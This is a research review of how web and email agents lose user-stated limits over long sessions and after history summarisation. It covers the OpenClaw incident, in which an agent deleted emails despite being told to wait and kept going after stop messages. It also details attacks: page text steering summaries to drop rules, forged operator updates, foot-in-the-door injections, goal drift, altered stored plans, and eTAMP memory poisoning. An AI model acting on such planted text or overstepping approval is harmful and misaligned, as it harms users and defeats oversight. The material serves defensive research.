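Chen found that GLM-5.1 never broke a visible policy in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, and concludes that length by itself was not the problem. But GLM-5.2, a later version, finished 8.9% of SCARBench tasks unsafely after about 6,000 tokens.

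Chance is probably not the whole explanation. The main text doesn't give the number of runs for the 5,900-token test, so that result could come from a small sample. But in Chen's larger set of trials, five models with the policy fully visible broke it in none of 270 runs, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is 1.4%.

The two benchmarks require different behavior. Chen's rules are general policies, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and the final request is for exactly what the policy forbids. The model can see the outside address and follow the policy by refusing. In SCARBench, the rule belongs to one earlier task, and the request to "delete the file" doesn't conflict with it. The agent has to recall that this deletion had a condition and then carry out an extra step that the request doesn't mention.

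If this explains the gap, a rule is more likely to lapse when nothing in the request shows that it applies. The owner's card rule would be fairly robust, because a payment form on the wrong site directly conflicts with it. Her rule about drafts would be weaker, because sending a message looks like a finished action even when the agent has skipped the required step. Running Chen's policies with SCARBench's histories, and SCARBench's policies with Chen's histories, would test this.

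### Repeating the constraint

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule near the end of the context, just before the agent acts. SCARBench tests this directly with two conditions that differ only in whether the final request repeats the rule. With a long history, repeating it cut the rate of unsafe completions from 12.4% to 1.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 31.1% to 2.5% for Qwen3.5-4B. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell much less, from 25.0% to 17.5%.

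A reminder needs to contain the rule itself to work well. Shen and colleagues tested several kinds of reminder on Qwen3.5-4B after long histories. A general instruction to recover and follow every requirement that still applied lowered unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%. Adding the three earlier messages that best matched the words of the new request lowered them to 16.5%. The most effective method used a model to extract the rule when the user first stated it and add it to the later request if it applied. This lowered unsafe completions to 4.3% and raised safe ones from 47.0% to 76.3%. This method is one half of STAR-Guard, a defence that also checks actions before they run.

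How often to repeat a rule is much less clear. Gamage proposes a measure called safe turn depth, the turn at which compliance with a rule falls through 50%. If compliance is c₁ at turn t₁, just above 50%, and c₂ at the next tested turn t₂, just below it, a straight line between them gives

safe turn depth = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)(c₁ − 0.5)/(c₁ − c₂)

Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points was 53% at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which puts its fall to 50% at turn 10.6 by interpolation. The corresponding figure for Qwen is turn 7.1. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 5.0 to 16.7 turns for Mistral and from 5.0 to 10.5 for Qwen. Gamage says that both estimates come from the runs with added tools, but Qwen's can only come from the runs without them, because with the tools its compliance was already at 10% by turn 5.

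Gamage recommends repeating the rules at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. The abstract says that repeating the rules restores compliance, but the paper reports no trial in which a model received them a second time. The term "safe" also understates the risk, because it describes a depth at which the model breaks the rule in half of its answers. Mistral already broke it in 27% of answers at turn 5, three turns after reading it. If a reminder only returns the model to that state, Mistral would still break the rule in about a quarter of its answers even with a reminder every three turns.

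Turns are also an awkward unit for a web agent. Gamage suggests converting the depth into a token budget, which is about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. An agent that keeps every page in its context would use that up on its third page.

Evidence from another setting suggests that a reminder's effect wears off. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) had models play characters in long conversations and scored how well they stayed in character. With three reminders per conversation, the score fell by about 5 points on average across stretches without a reminder and hardly changed across stretches with one. The stretches without reminders include the start of the conversation, when the score may have been falling fastest anyway. The overall decline was only slightly smaller with five reminders than with three, and because the two schedules were run separately, the comparison can't isolate the effect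 of frequency.

A harness can also tie reminders to events. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that stops testing its edits, although the instruction to test them is still in its system prompt. Repeating the whole prompt every few turns would use tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that point, so the harness inserts a short reminder when a particular situation arises. The developers found that models complied noticeably more often when the reminders were sent as user messages rather than system messages. For the errand, the reminders would naturally come just before each safety-critical opportunity, such as an order or a message. The harness then has to detect those moments, which is harder when a button marked "Continue" places the order.

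Repeating a few short rules adds few tokens. Repeating the owner's fifty tokens at all thirty steps would add 1,500 tokens even if every copy stayed in the history, less than 1% of a 200,000-token window. Chen's results also give no sign that repetition makes agents too cautious. With the rule reinserted after each summary, three models completed 99% of the actions that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in the full history.

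However, repeating a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. The agents Levy and colleagues tested, which ran on a 2024 model, often broke rules attached to every observation. Even GPT-5.5's remaining 1.0% rate of unsafe completions would add up over many tasks. A reminder of the $100 limit also doesn't include how much the agent has already spent.

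## Constraints lost when the history is summarised

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that manages a user's email and calendar, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". It began running commands to clear out everything older than a certain date. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it had deleted hundreds of emails.

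Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when its history was summarised. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible but rests on her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She also wrote that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and may have missed some.

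Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, because those were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that, according to readers, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", whereas her messages contained other words. The agent later admitted violating her instruction. But it was answering a question about that instruction, so the admission doesn't show that the instruction was still in its context when it deleted the emails.

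### Why summaries leave constraints out

The model that writes the summary is usually told to help the agent continue its task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints two of the prompts in use. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary is meant to provide continuity and should contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The prompt doesn't mention constraints. The other, the Pi prompt used by OpenClaw, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but the model may write "(none)" under it.

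A standing constraint is easy to overlook in a long history. The user typically states it once, near the start, and it isn't a result or a next step. When the agent obeys a prohibition, it also adds nothing to the history that mentions the rule again. By the twentieth page of the spare-parts errand, the pump's price may have appeared a dozen times and the rule about drafts only once. Wang and colleagues found that constraints survived more often in some coding sessions, where the agent had restated them while it worked.

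Summaries are also very short. In the Wang tests, histories of about 100,000 tokens became summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens, an average reduction of 182 times. If a summary shortened everything equally, the washing-machine owner's fifty tokens of limits would shrink to about a quarter of one token. The limits stay in the summary only if the summarising model gives them far more than a proportional share of the space. Longer histories leave less room for each detail, because the summaries were almost the same length whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000.

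A summary can also change the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the user asked the agent to suggest what to delete. The summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails, which was a reasonable reading of the only instructions it still had.

### Recreating the inbox incident

That session comes from an experiment modelled on Yue's account. Wang and colleagues gave a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary written using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

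The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. When the scripted user restated the constraint in the first message after the summary, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The summary included the constraint in 25 sessions and omitted it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). However, the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each of which was continued five times with a different phrase, such as "Continue" or "Keep going". Only five summaries kept the constraint, and the 28 sessions with deletions could have come from as few as six of the other fifteen. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but that result also comes from only 20 separate runs, so the true rate could be up to about 17%.

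The effect of restating the constraint is stronger evidence, because both conditions started from the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in that reminder. It suggests that the missing rule caused many of the deletions. In no condition did the agent read past 100,000 tokens without a summary, so the experiment can't show how many deletions would have happened anyway as the agent neared the end of the inbox.

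The 13 failures after a reminder show that restoring the rule isn't always enough. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. The summary may also have contributed to these failures, since it describes the job as deleting emails, which is at odds with a reminder to wait.

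### How often constraints survive

To measure the loss more broadly, Wang and colleagues then wrote 15 constraints, such as drafting emails without sending them, staying out of a confidential folder and giving measurements in metric units. They placed each one at the start of 50 long histories of three kinds: chats, tasks carried out with tools, and web research. GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the summary. Its judgements matched a human's on all 50 examples the human checked.

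The methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. The table shows the percentage kept by each summarising model and prompt.

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
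| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% is a poor guide to any particular product. It matches the plain average of these 18 figures plus six from two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly every constraint. The open-weight models in the table kept 9% on average, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%, although its histories were more than twice as long.

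The web research histories are most like a web agent's, because the user speaks once and the agent then searches and opens pages by itself. On these, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.0% of the constraints with the Pi prompt and 26.0% with Anthropic's. A heading for constraints can therefore make a large difference with a capable model. But in the chats, the same model did worse with the Pi prompt. Each chat history joined many separate conversations, so a constraint from the first one may have looked irrelevant to the last.

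Summaries also lose more constraints when the history is longer and when the constraints appear early in it. In the tool-use histories, the best methods kept about 90% of constraints when the history had 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints placed at the start, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. The instruction to summarise comes directly after the history, so the last constraints are closest to it. Users tend to state their constraints at the start, where they are most likely to be lost. Introducing a constraint as important raised the same model's retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

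Losing a constraint doesn't always lead the agent to break it. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that real users had written in software bug reports, together with the coding sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. But models that had to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response after compaction chose the compliant one 80% to 86% of the time. Many of these constraints presumably described what a careful programmer would do anyway.

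Agents can also break a constraint that is still in their context. With the full tool-use history, including the constraint, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 65% of the time, compared with 58% after compaction with Anthropic's prompt and 46% when the constraint was never stated. Two smaller models complied more often after compaction than with the full history. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 46% to 60%, and Gemma-4-E4B from 39% to 46%. With the constraint added after the summary, all three models complied at least 98% of the time, so a short context with the constraint near the end can work better than a complete history.

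### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

Chen tested what agents do once a rule is lost from their history. Agents were given a rule and some routine work, then asked to do exactly what the rule forbade. Agents with the full history never broke the rule. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs, so the rate after compaction was almost two-thirds of the rate with no rule at all.

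The study includes 1,323 runs across seven models and seven conditions, so each model had only 27 runs with ordinary compaction, too few to rank the models reliably. The overall effect is better established. In a larger repeat with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

Violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Across those five models, the agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it. The summaries that kept the rule might also have differed in other ways, so Chen edited summaries to test this. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

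Nearly all of the increase came from soft rules, which a model has not been trained to follow without being told. A safety test that covers only hard norms would therefore miss most of the increase.

One model can write the summary and another can act on it, so Chen tested every pairing of three models on the soft rules. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, out of 15 runs for each pairing.

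| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 had looked robust in the main test, where its own summaries protected it, but it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from another model's summary. Both the summarising model and the acting model affect the violation rate, but the summarising model has about twice the effect. Averaged over the pairings, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model summarises, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acts. Chen's conclusion that the summarising model drives the failure and the acting model doesn't goes further than the table supports. A developer who uses a cheap model for summaries and an expensive one for actions may be saving money on the model that matters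 more for keeping the rule.

Chen made the summaries deliberately short, so ordinary ones might do less harm. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% of summaries kept it and agents broke it in 28% of runs. A 15-word summary would be useless to most working agents, but the summaries in the inbox and retention tests had no such tight limit and still lost most of their constraints, apparently because the histories were much longer. The amount of compression seems to matter more than the word limit.

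### Losing more with each round

A long session may go through many rounds of compaction. With the token cap that Yin and colleagues used, the first round would come at about the errand's fourth page. Each later round summarises the previous summary along with the new work. A constraint lost in one round can't come back in the next unless the user repeats it or the harness has another copy.

*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) measured this loss with 20 decisions scattered through a simulated 88-turn project conversation. One was to avoid a particular database product because the client had vetoed it, and another was to retry failed requests seven times instead of the usual three. The model's answers still got 91% of the decisions right after one round of summarisation, 62% after two and 46% after three. When the model lost a decision, it went back to a common default without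 expressing any doubt, so only someone who remembered the original decision would have noticed.

These are averages over five repetitions, and the items are project decisions, not safety rules. Each round also compressed the conversation further, from 9-fold after the first to 31-fold after the third, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated summarising from that of total compression. Zahn and Chana propose their own external memory system as the remedy, which gives them an interest in showing that summaries fail.

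The difference between the 91% and the 17% average in the retention tests may be due to the amount of compression. The first round compressed the conversation by a factor of only 9, compared with an average of 182 in those tests. Short histories in the retention tests also did well. In Chen's results, violations rose with repeated compaction, from 0% with none to 78% after four rounds.

This makes it hard to choose when to compact. If a harness waits until the context is nearly full, it has to compress a long history heavily, but if it compacts early, it has to compact more often. Wang and colleagues measured only single rounds of compaction, so their results favour shorter histories but don't show which schedule keeps more constraints over a whole session.

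### When page content influences the summary

The summarising model reads the whole history, including text from web pages, so an attacker can use a page to make the summary less likely to mention a rule. This is a form of prompt injection, but it removes one of the user's instructions instead of adding one of the attacker's. In the spare-parts errand, text on a product page might lead the summary to omit the rule about drafts. The agent could then message the seller as an ordinary part of the order, and a filter for suspicious actions would have little to detect.

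Chen tried this with a fixed text in two forms, one relying on the volume of added material and the other addressed to the summarising model. On average, agents broke the rule in 26% and 28% of runs, compared with 30% under ordinary compaction without an attacker. Results differed between models, though each model's rate is based on only 27 runs. With the text addressed to the summarising model, GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from 0% under ordinary compaction to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 19% to 0%.

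Attacks tuned to a particular model were much more effective. Chen tried several wordings on three models and kept the most effective one for each. These wordings led to violations in 65% to 100% of runs on soft rules. A long document with no instruction to the summarising model led to violations in 40% to 85% of runs, so the wording accounts for only part of the effect. Choosing the best of several results also tends to overstate how well a wording would work the next time. Still, a model's resistance to one fixed text is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can experiment.

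In a test on three models, labelling web content as untrusted left violations at about 40%, the same as with no defence. Such labels may stop an agent from following instructions on a page, but they can't restore a rule missing from the summary.

### What agent software does when it compacts

Whether a rule is at risk depends on where the harness stores it. Chen delivered the same soft rules in four ways before compacting the history. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user instruction, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from tool output.

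This is a problem for web agents because people state their limits in user messages. Microsoft's Agent Framework keeps system messages when it compacts the history, as Chen notes, but that protects only the rules developers put there. A harness that puts the user's goal in the system message, as OpenHands does, should also protect any limits stated with that goal, though putting them there may weaken the model's refusals.

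Chen also ran the test through several widely available frameworks, with 20 runs for each combination of model and framework:

- **LangGraph**, with a step that summarises older messages, led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to break the rule in 65% of runs.
- **LangMem**, using its own summarising component, led to violations in 95% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 70% with GLM-5.1.
- **AutoGen** has a buffer that keeps only the latest messages. The rule always fell out of it, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule every time.

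These are building blocks for developers, and finished products may add their own protections. For example, the contents of OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. Yue's agent wrote her rule into its memory after the incident. The memory entries in Chen's test, by contrast, became part of the history and were summarised with everything else.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

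The simplest remedy is to ask the model to keep the constraints. Wang and colleagues added two sentences to Anthropic's prompt, telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint and to state each one explicitly, and tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the summaries still lost most of the constraints.

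A harness can also keep the user's first message as written instead of summarising it. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, the one that kept the oldest turn along with the newest ones produced no violations. This would protect the washing-machine owner's three limits, because she stated them at the start. If she added a fourth after the second shop, the harness would still summarise it.

Constraint pinning avoids this by keeping the rules in a separate store that the harness doesn't summarise. After every round of compaction, the harness adds the store's exact text back. With pinning, none of Chen's seven models broke a rule after ordinary compaction or under the two fixed attacks. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning also worked when Chen stored the relevant rule among 15 others.

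Pinning works only if the harness can identify the constraints, and Chen notes that it doesn't cover those that nobody has stated explicitly. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for explicit constraints. After each user message, a small model checks for new constraints and adds them to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The extractor captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three kinds of history. Compliance rose from about 54% with the summary alone to between 93% and 96% with the list added. The checks took at most 13 seconds in total for a 100,000-token history.

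The extractor takes constraints only from what the user writes, so text on a web page can't easily add a false rule to the list. For the same reason, it would miss a company policy that the agent reads in a document. It was weakest on constraints about actions, which matter most for a web agent. It captured 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats.

The extractor may also do worse on limits like those in the errand. Its prompt tells the model to record an instruction only if it would still apply after the user moved on to an unrelated question, and to ignore instructions that concern only the current task. The $100 limit covers one order of spare parts and Yue's instruction was about a single inbox, so the extractor might leave out either. By default, the constraints in Wang and colleagues' tests began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them much easier to recognise than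 most instructions people type.

A stored rule also has to change when the user changes her mind. If she raises her spending limit to $120, a list that still contains the old figure could block a purchase she has approved, and a list that contains both figures would leave the agent to guess which one applies. The retention scores don't measure this, because they only show whether a constraint is still there.

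If the rules can be updated during a session, attackers can present their own text as an update. When Chen placed a fake operator update in the recent part of the context, violations with pinning rose from 0% to 17%. The rate was 10% when the pinned rules were labelled as ones that no later message could override, but with 60 runs in each condition, the difference between 17% and 10% could be due to chance. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish genuine updates from forged ones when both arrive as text in the same context, and that genuine updates therefore need to come through a channel that page content can't use.

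## How the record of past actions can mislead the agent

A harness can keep the washing-machine owner's three limits in the context for the whole session, but the agent still has to apply them to its record of what has happened so far. On the spare-parts errand, that record could mislead it in several ways. The agent may do one small thing that a page asks for and then go on to do a larger one. It may misread a slow page and order the same pump twice. Someone may have altered the record, or planted text in it during an earlier errand. And after several failed attempts to pay, the agent may try a method that the owner ruled out.

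### Earlier steps as precedent

People who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one afterwards, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) tested for a similar effect in agents that write a short "thought" before each action. The researchers took 510 prompt injections, each asking for one harmful action, and added a harmless request such as a simple sum. On the errand, a review might ask the agent to convert the pump's price into euros and then to message the seller. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over eight harmless requests.

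| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request only | 9.3 | 30.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| With a harmless request the agent can carry out | 54.1 | 66.2 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| With a harmless request for a tool the agent lacks | 29.0 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 67.7 |

Adding the harmless request raised the attack success rate for every model when the agent had the tool to carry it out. These figures understate the effect because they leave out runs with malformed output. Llama 3.1 gave valid output in only 51% of runs with the harmful request alone, compared with 89% when the harmless request was included. If malformed runs count as failed attacks, its attack success rate rises from about 36% with the harmful request alone to 81% with both.

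The evidence is weaker for requests that the agent can't carry out. Nakash and colleagues report that the attack still works with such requests, but they base this on the calculator, which did better than most of the other seven tools. On average, the unusable request helped the attack against two models and made no useful difference against the two Llama models.

Researchers proposed that the agent judges a request while writing its thought and seldom reconsiders afterwards. To test this, they wrote part of the agent's first thought. When that thought included the harmful action, GPT-4o-mini carried it out 95.4% of the time. When it mentioned only the harmless sum, the rate was 83.3%, compared with 65.5% when the agent wrote its own thought.

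Precedent can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attack also beat the plain injection when the harmless step was set to follow the harmful one, so the agent had not yet complied with anything. Putting the harmless request earlier in the text had a larger effect (13.1 percentage points on average) than having the agent carry it out earlier (4.6 points). The harmless request may work partly by making the whole passage look like an ordinary to-do list.

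A second model that reviewed each thought for safety cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 65.5% to 2.0%. It also flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. At that rate, a 30-step task would trigger about five false alarms. A reviewer that looked only for signs of hesitation raised no false alarms but left the success rate at 62.0%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and another model simulated the tools' responses, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

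### Spreading an aim over many steps

Later work has looked at longer sessions, in which an agent's goal may shift gradually. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, credit Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) with showing that agents are susceptible to this influence. AgentLAB uses it as one of five attacks in a benchmark of 644 test cases across 28 simulated environments.

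In the goal-drift attack, a shopping agent has instructions to prefer cheaper products, but the product descriptions and search results it reads keep promoting some other aim, such as a particular brand. Each passage looks like normal marketing. A second attack, task injection, uses a plausible intermediate step to add a task to the one the user gave. For example, an agent adding a calendar event first gets a reason to search the user's email, and the search then gives it a reason to send a message. In a third attack, tool chaining, the user is the attacker and asks for a series of tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

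| Model | Goal drift | Task injection, single message | Task injection, several turns | Tool chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 62.5 | 79.9 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4 | 50.7 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

GPT-5.1 almost never obeyed a single planted message, but its goal drifted in nearly three-quarters of cases. Training a model to ignore planted commands may therefore do little against planted preferences. The washing-machine owner asked for a price comparison, but an agent that has read thirty pages praising original parts might start comparing brands instead.

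Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradual attacks work better than direct ones, but the attacks they compared differed in more than length. The direct attack was a single message from a fixed template, whereas a team of models wrote the longer attacks and revised them in response to the agent's behaviour. Success also rose with the number of turns, from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% with five for task injection against GPT-4o. But each turn gives the attacker another attempt, and an attack split into several steps can't finish in one turn. The results show that attackers who work over several turns do well, but they don't establish that the agent's earlier steps made its later ones more likely.

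AgentLAB also tested repeating the user's request at every turn. Averaged over the six models, this lowered the success rate of goal-drift attacks from 56% to 33%, but that of task injection only from 54% to 47%. Repeating the request probably helps more against goal drift because it exposes the conflict between the request and the new goal. An added task doesn't conflict with the request, so an agent can "compare the parts and order them" and also email a stranger. A reminder of the owner's rule about drafts would cover that case, but AgentLAB repeated only the request.

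### When the record doesn't match what happened

An agent can also go wrong without any attacker, by misreading the outcome of its own action. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of agents on long tasks into seven types. The study collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on its benchmark, HORIZON, which covers web browsing, operating systems, databases and robot arms.

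Wang, Bai and colleagues distinguish false transitions, in which the agent believes that something happened when it didn't, from missed transitions, in which something happened but the agent didn't notice. In one of their web examples, a page loads slowly while a banner pops up. The agent concludes that it has reached one person's profile when the browser is still showing another's, and its next actions apply to the wrong person. In a second example, a click fails and the agent repeats it over many steps without checking why.

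A missed transition could lead the agent to break the errand's $100 limit. Suppose the agent orders a $45 pump and the confirmation page stalls. The agent records that the order failed and places it again. Its record now shows $45 spent, although the shop has charged $90. When it finds a door seal for $30, it calculates a total of $75 and places the order. The real total is $120. The agent had the limit in its context, applied it and did the sum correctly, so a reminder or a pinned copy of the limit would not have prevented this, but checking the shop's list of orders before trying again would have.

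If the agent records a page change that didn't happen, it could break a rule that it may use a card at only one shop. Suppose it clicks a link to that shop, records that it has arrived and starts filling in the payment form. If the click failed, the form belongs to another shop. The agent could catch the mistake by checking the browser's current address instead of relying on its own note.

The longer-term result is what HORIZON calls "history error accumulation," where a small mistake stays in the agent's working record and later steps treat it as correct. The agent's reasoning can then be consistent but wrong, which makes the original mistake hard to find. Compaction could make this worse, because a summary may keep "spent $45" but omit the stalled page that would have cast doubt on it.

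Past approvals can mislead the agent in a similar way. Suppose the owner reads a draft message for the first shop and answers "yes, send it". Ten steps later, the agent has written a different message to the second shop. The owner's "yes" is still in its context, but nothing may link it to the first draft, so the agent could treat it as permission to send messages in general. Storing each approval with the exact text and recipient would make this mistake less likely. HORIZON has no separate category for approvals, so it gives no rate for this error.

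HORIZON also doesn't give a rate for duplicate orders or wrong-page actions. It groups misread pages with misunderstood instructions, poor planning and accumulated errors, which together account for 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% come from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Both figures cover failures to complete a task, so an agent that orders two pumps by mistake may still count as successful if the test checks only that a pump was ordered.

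A language model assigned the categories, and its work was checked only on small samples. Two human experts labeled 40 failed trajectories with an agreement score (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.61. Agreement between the model and one human was 0.84, also on 40 trajectories. The higher score may partly reflect how the team calibrated the model, since the model is unlikely to apply the categories better than a second expert does. The categories are useful as a list of what can go wrong, but the percentages are rough.

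### When someone alters the record

Some harnesses store the agent's history or plan where other software can reach it, such as in unprotected files on the user's computer, on an outside cloud service, or somewhere a browser extension can access. Patlan and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can edit that stored text directly but can't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code.

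Researchers attacked two web agents running on GPT-4o, Browser Use and Agent-E, by adding steps to their stored text. Browser Use chooses each step based on the goal and its history. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of steps at the start and returns to it after each one. In 45 everyday web tasks, the researchers tried to make the agents send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site.

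Added steps worked more often when they fit the user's task. On Browser Use, a step unrelated to the task worked 19% of the time, and one on the same subject worked 31% of the time. The most effective edits, which worked 63% of the time, linked the user's task to the attacker's through a sensible step in between. On the errand, each step of an altered plan might give a reason for the next: the agent compares pumps, checks delivery costs, looks up the owner's address for that purpose, and finally sends the address to a third party.

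Agent-E did somewhat better. Its planner compares each step with the user's request and rejects obvious misfits, which kept the success rate to 20.6% for steps on the same subject. Linked steps still succeeded 46% of the time, even with the data tags and safety guidelines that had stopped most simple injections from web pages. These defenses were probably less effective here because the tags go around outside content, and the plan is the agent's own, untagged text.

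In separate tests on Agent-E, task-related edits to the record changed the agent's answers to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones, where the agent can check the record against the facts. This suggests that an altered record could more easily change which of two similar pumps the agent recommends to the washing-machine owner than the price it reports.

These results show what a corrupted record can do once an attacker has access to it, but not how often attackers get that access. The two agents also relied on a 2024 model. An attacker who can edit files on the user's computer may have simpler ways to steal her address.

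### Text that waits for a later task

An attacker may not need access to the stored record if the agent copies the attacker's text into it. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called eTAMP (Environment-injected Trajectory-based Agent Memory Poisoning). It targets web agents that save whole trajectories, including the text of the pages they read, and retrieve similar ones to help with later tasks.

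On the errand, the attack might work like this:

1. A seller plants an instruction in the description of a drain pump. It tells the agent to do something only when it is on a certain forum.
2. The agent reads the description while comparing parts. The condition isn't met, so it finishes the errand normally, and the harness saves the trajectory.
3. Weeks later, the owner asks the agent to find advice about washing machines on the forum. The memory system retrieves the earlier errand because the subjects are similar.
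4. The agent is now on the forum with the planted text in its context, and it posts a glowing review of the seller's pump.

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally. The attacker chooses a text x so as to maximise

Pr[g ∈ Traj(π, T_B, E_B, m_A)]

Here g is the action the attacker wants, π is the agent, T_B is the later task, E_B is the site where it takes place, m_A is the stored memory of the earlier task, and Traj is the resulting trajectory. The maximum is subject to the condition that the earlier task turns out just as it would have without x, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. In full runs of the earlier task, the planted text triggered the action too soon in at most two of about 280 cases.

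The delay makes the attack hard to stop with permissions granted task by task. During the errand, the agent may have permission to use only the shops, so it couldn't post on the forum. It posts later, during a task that allows it to use the forum, so it never acts on a site that its current task doesn't allow. A rule that requires confirmation before any post would still apply, because it depends on the action, not the site. Zou and colleagues didn't test the attack against a permission system, and claim only that it defeats such systems in principle.

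The planted text can also remain in the agent's context longer than the owner's limits. She gave her rule about drafts as part of the spare-parts errand, so unless the harness carries it over, the agent starts the forum task with the seller's instruction in its context but not her rule.

### How well the attack works

The tests used about 280 pairs of tasks on replicas of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. The second task in each pair took place on a different site from the first. One planted text combined well-known injection tricks, and another imitated an urgent system message. The table shows how often the agent took the attacker's action during the second task, and how often it completed its tasks when there was no attack.

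| Model | Known tricks (%) | Imitation system message (%) | Tasks completed without interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 2.5 | 14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.5 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
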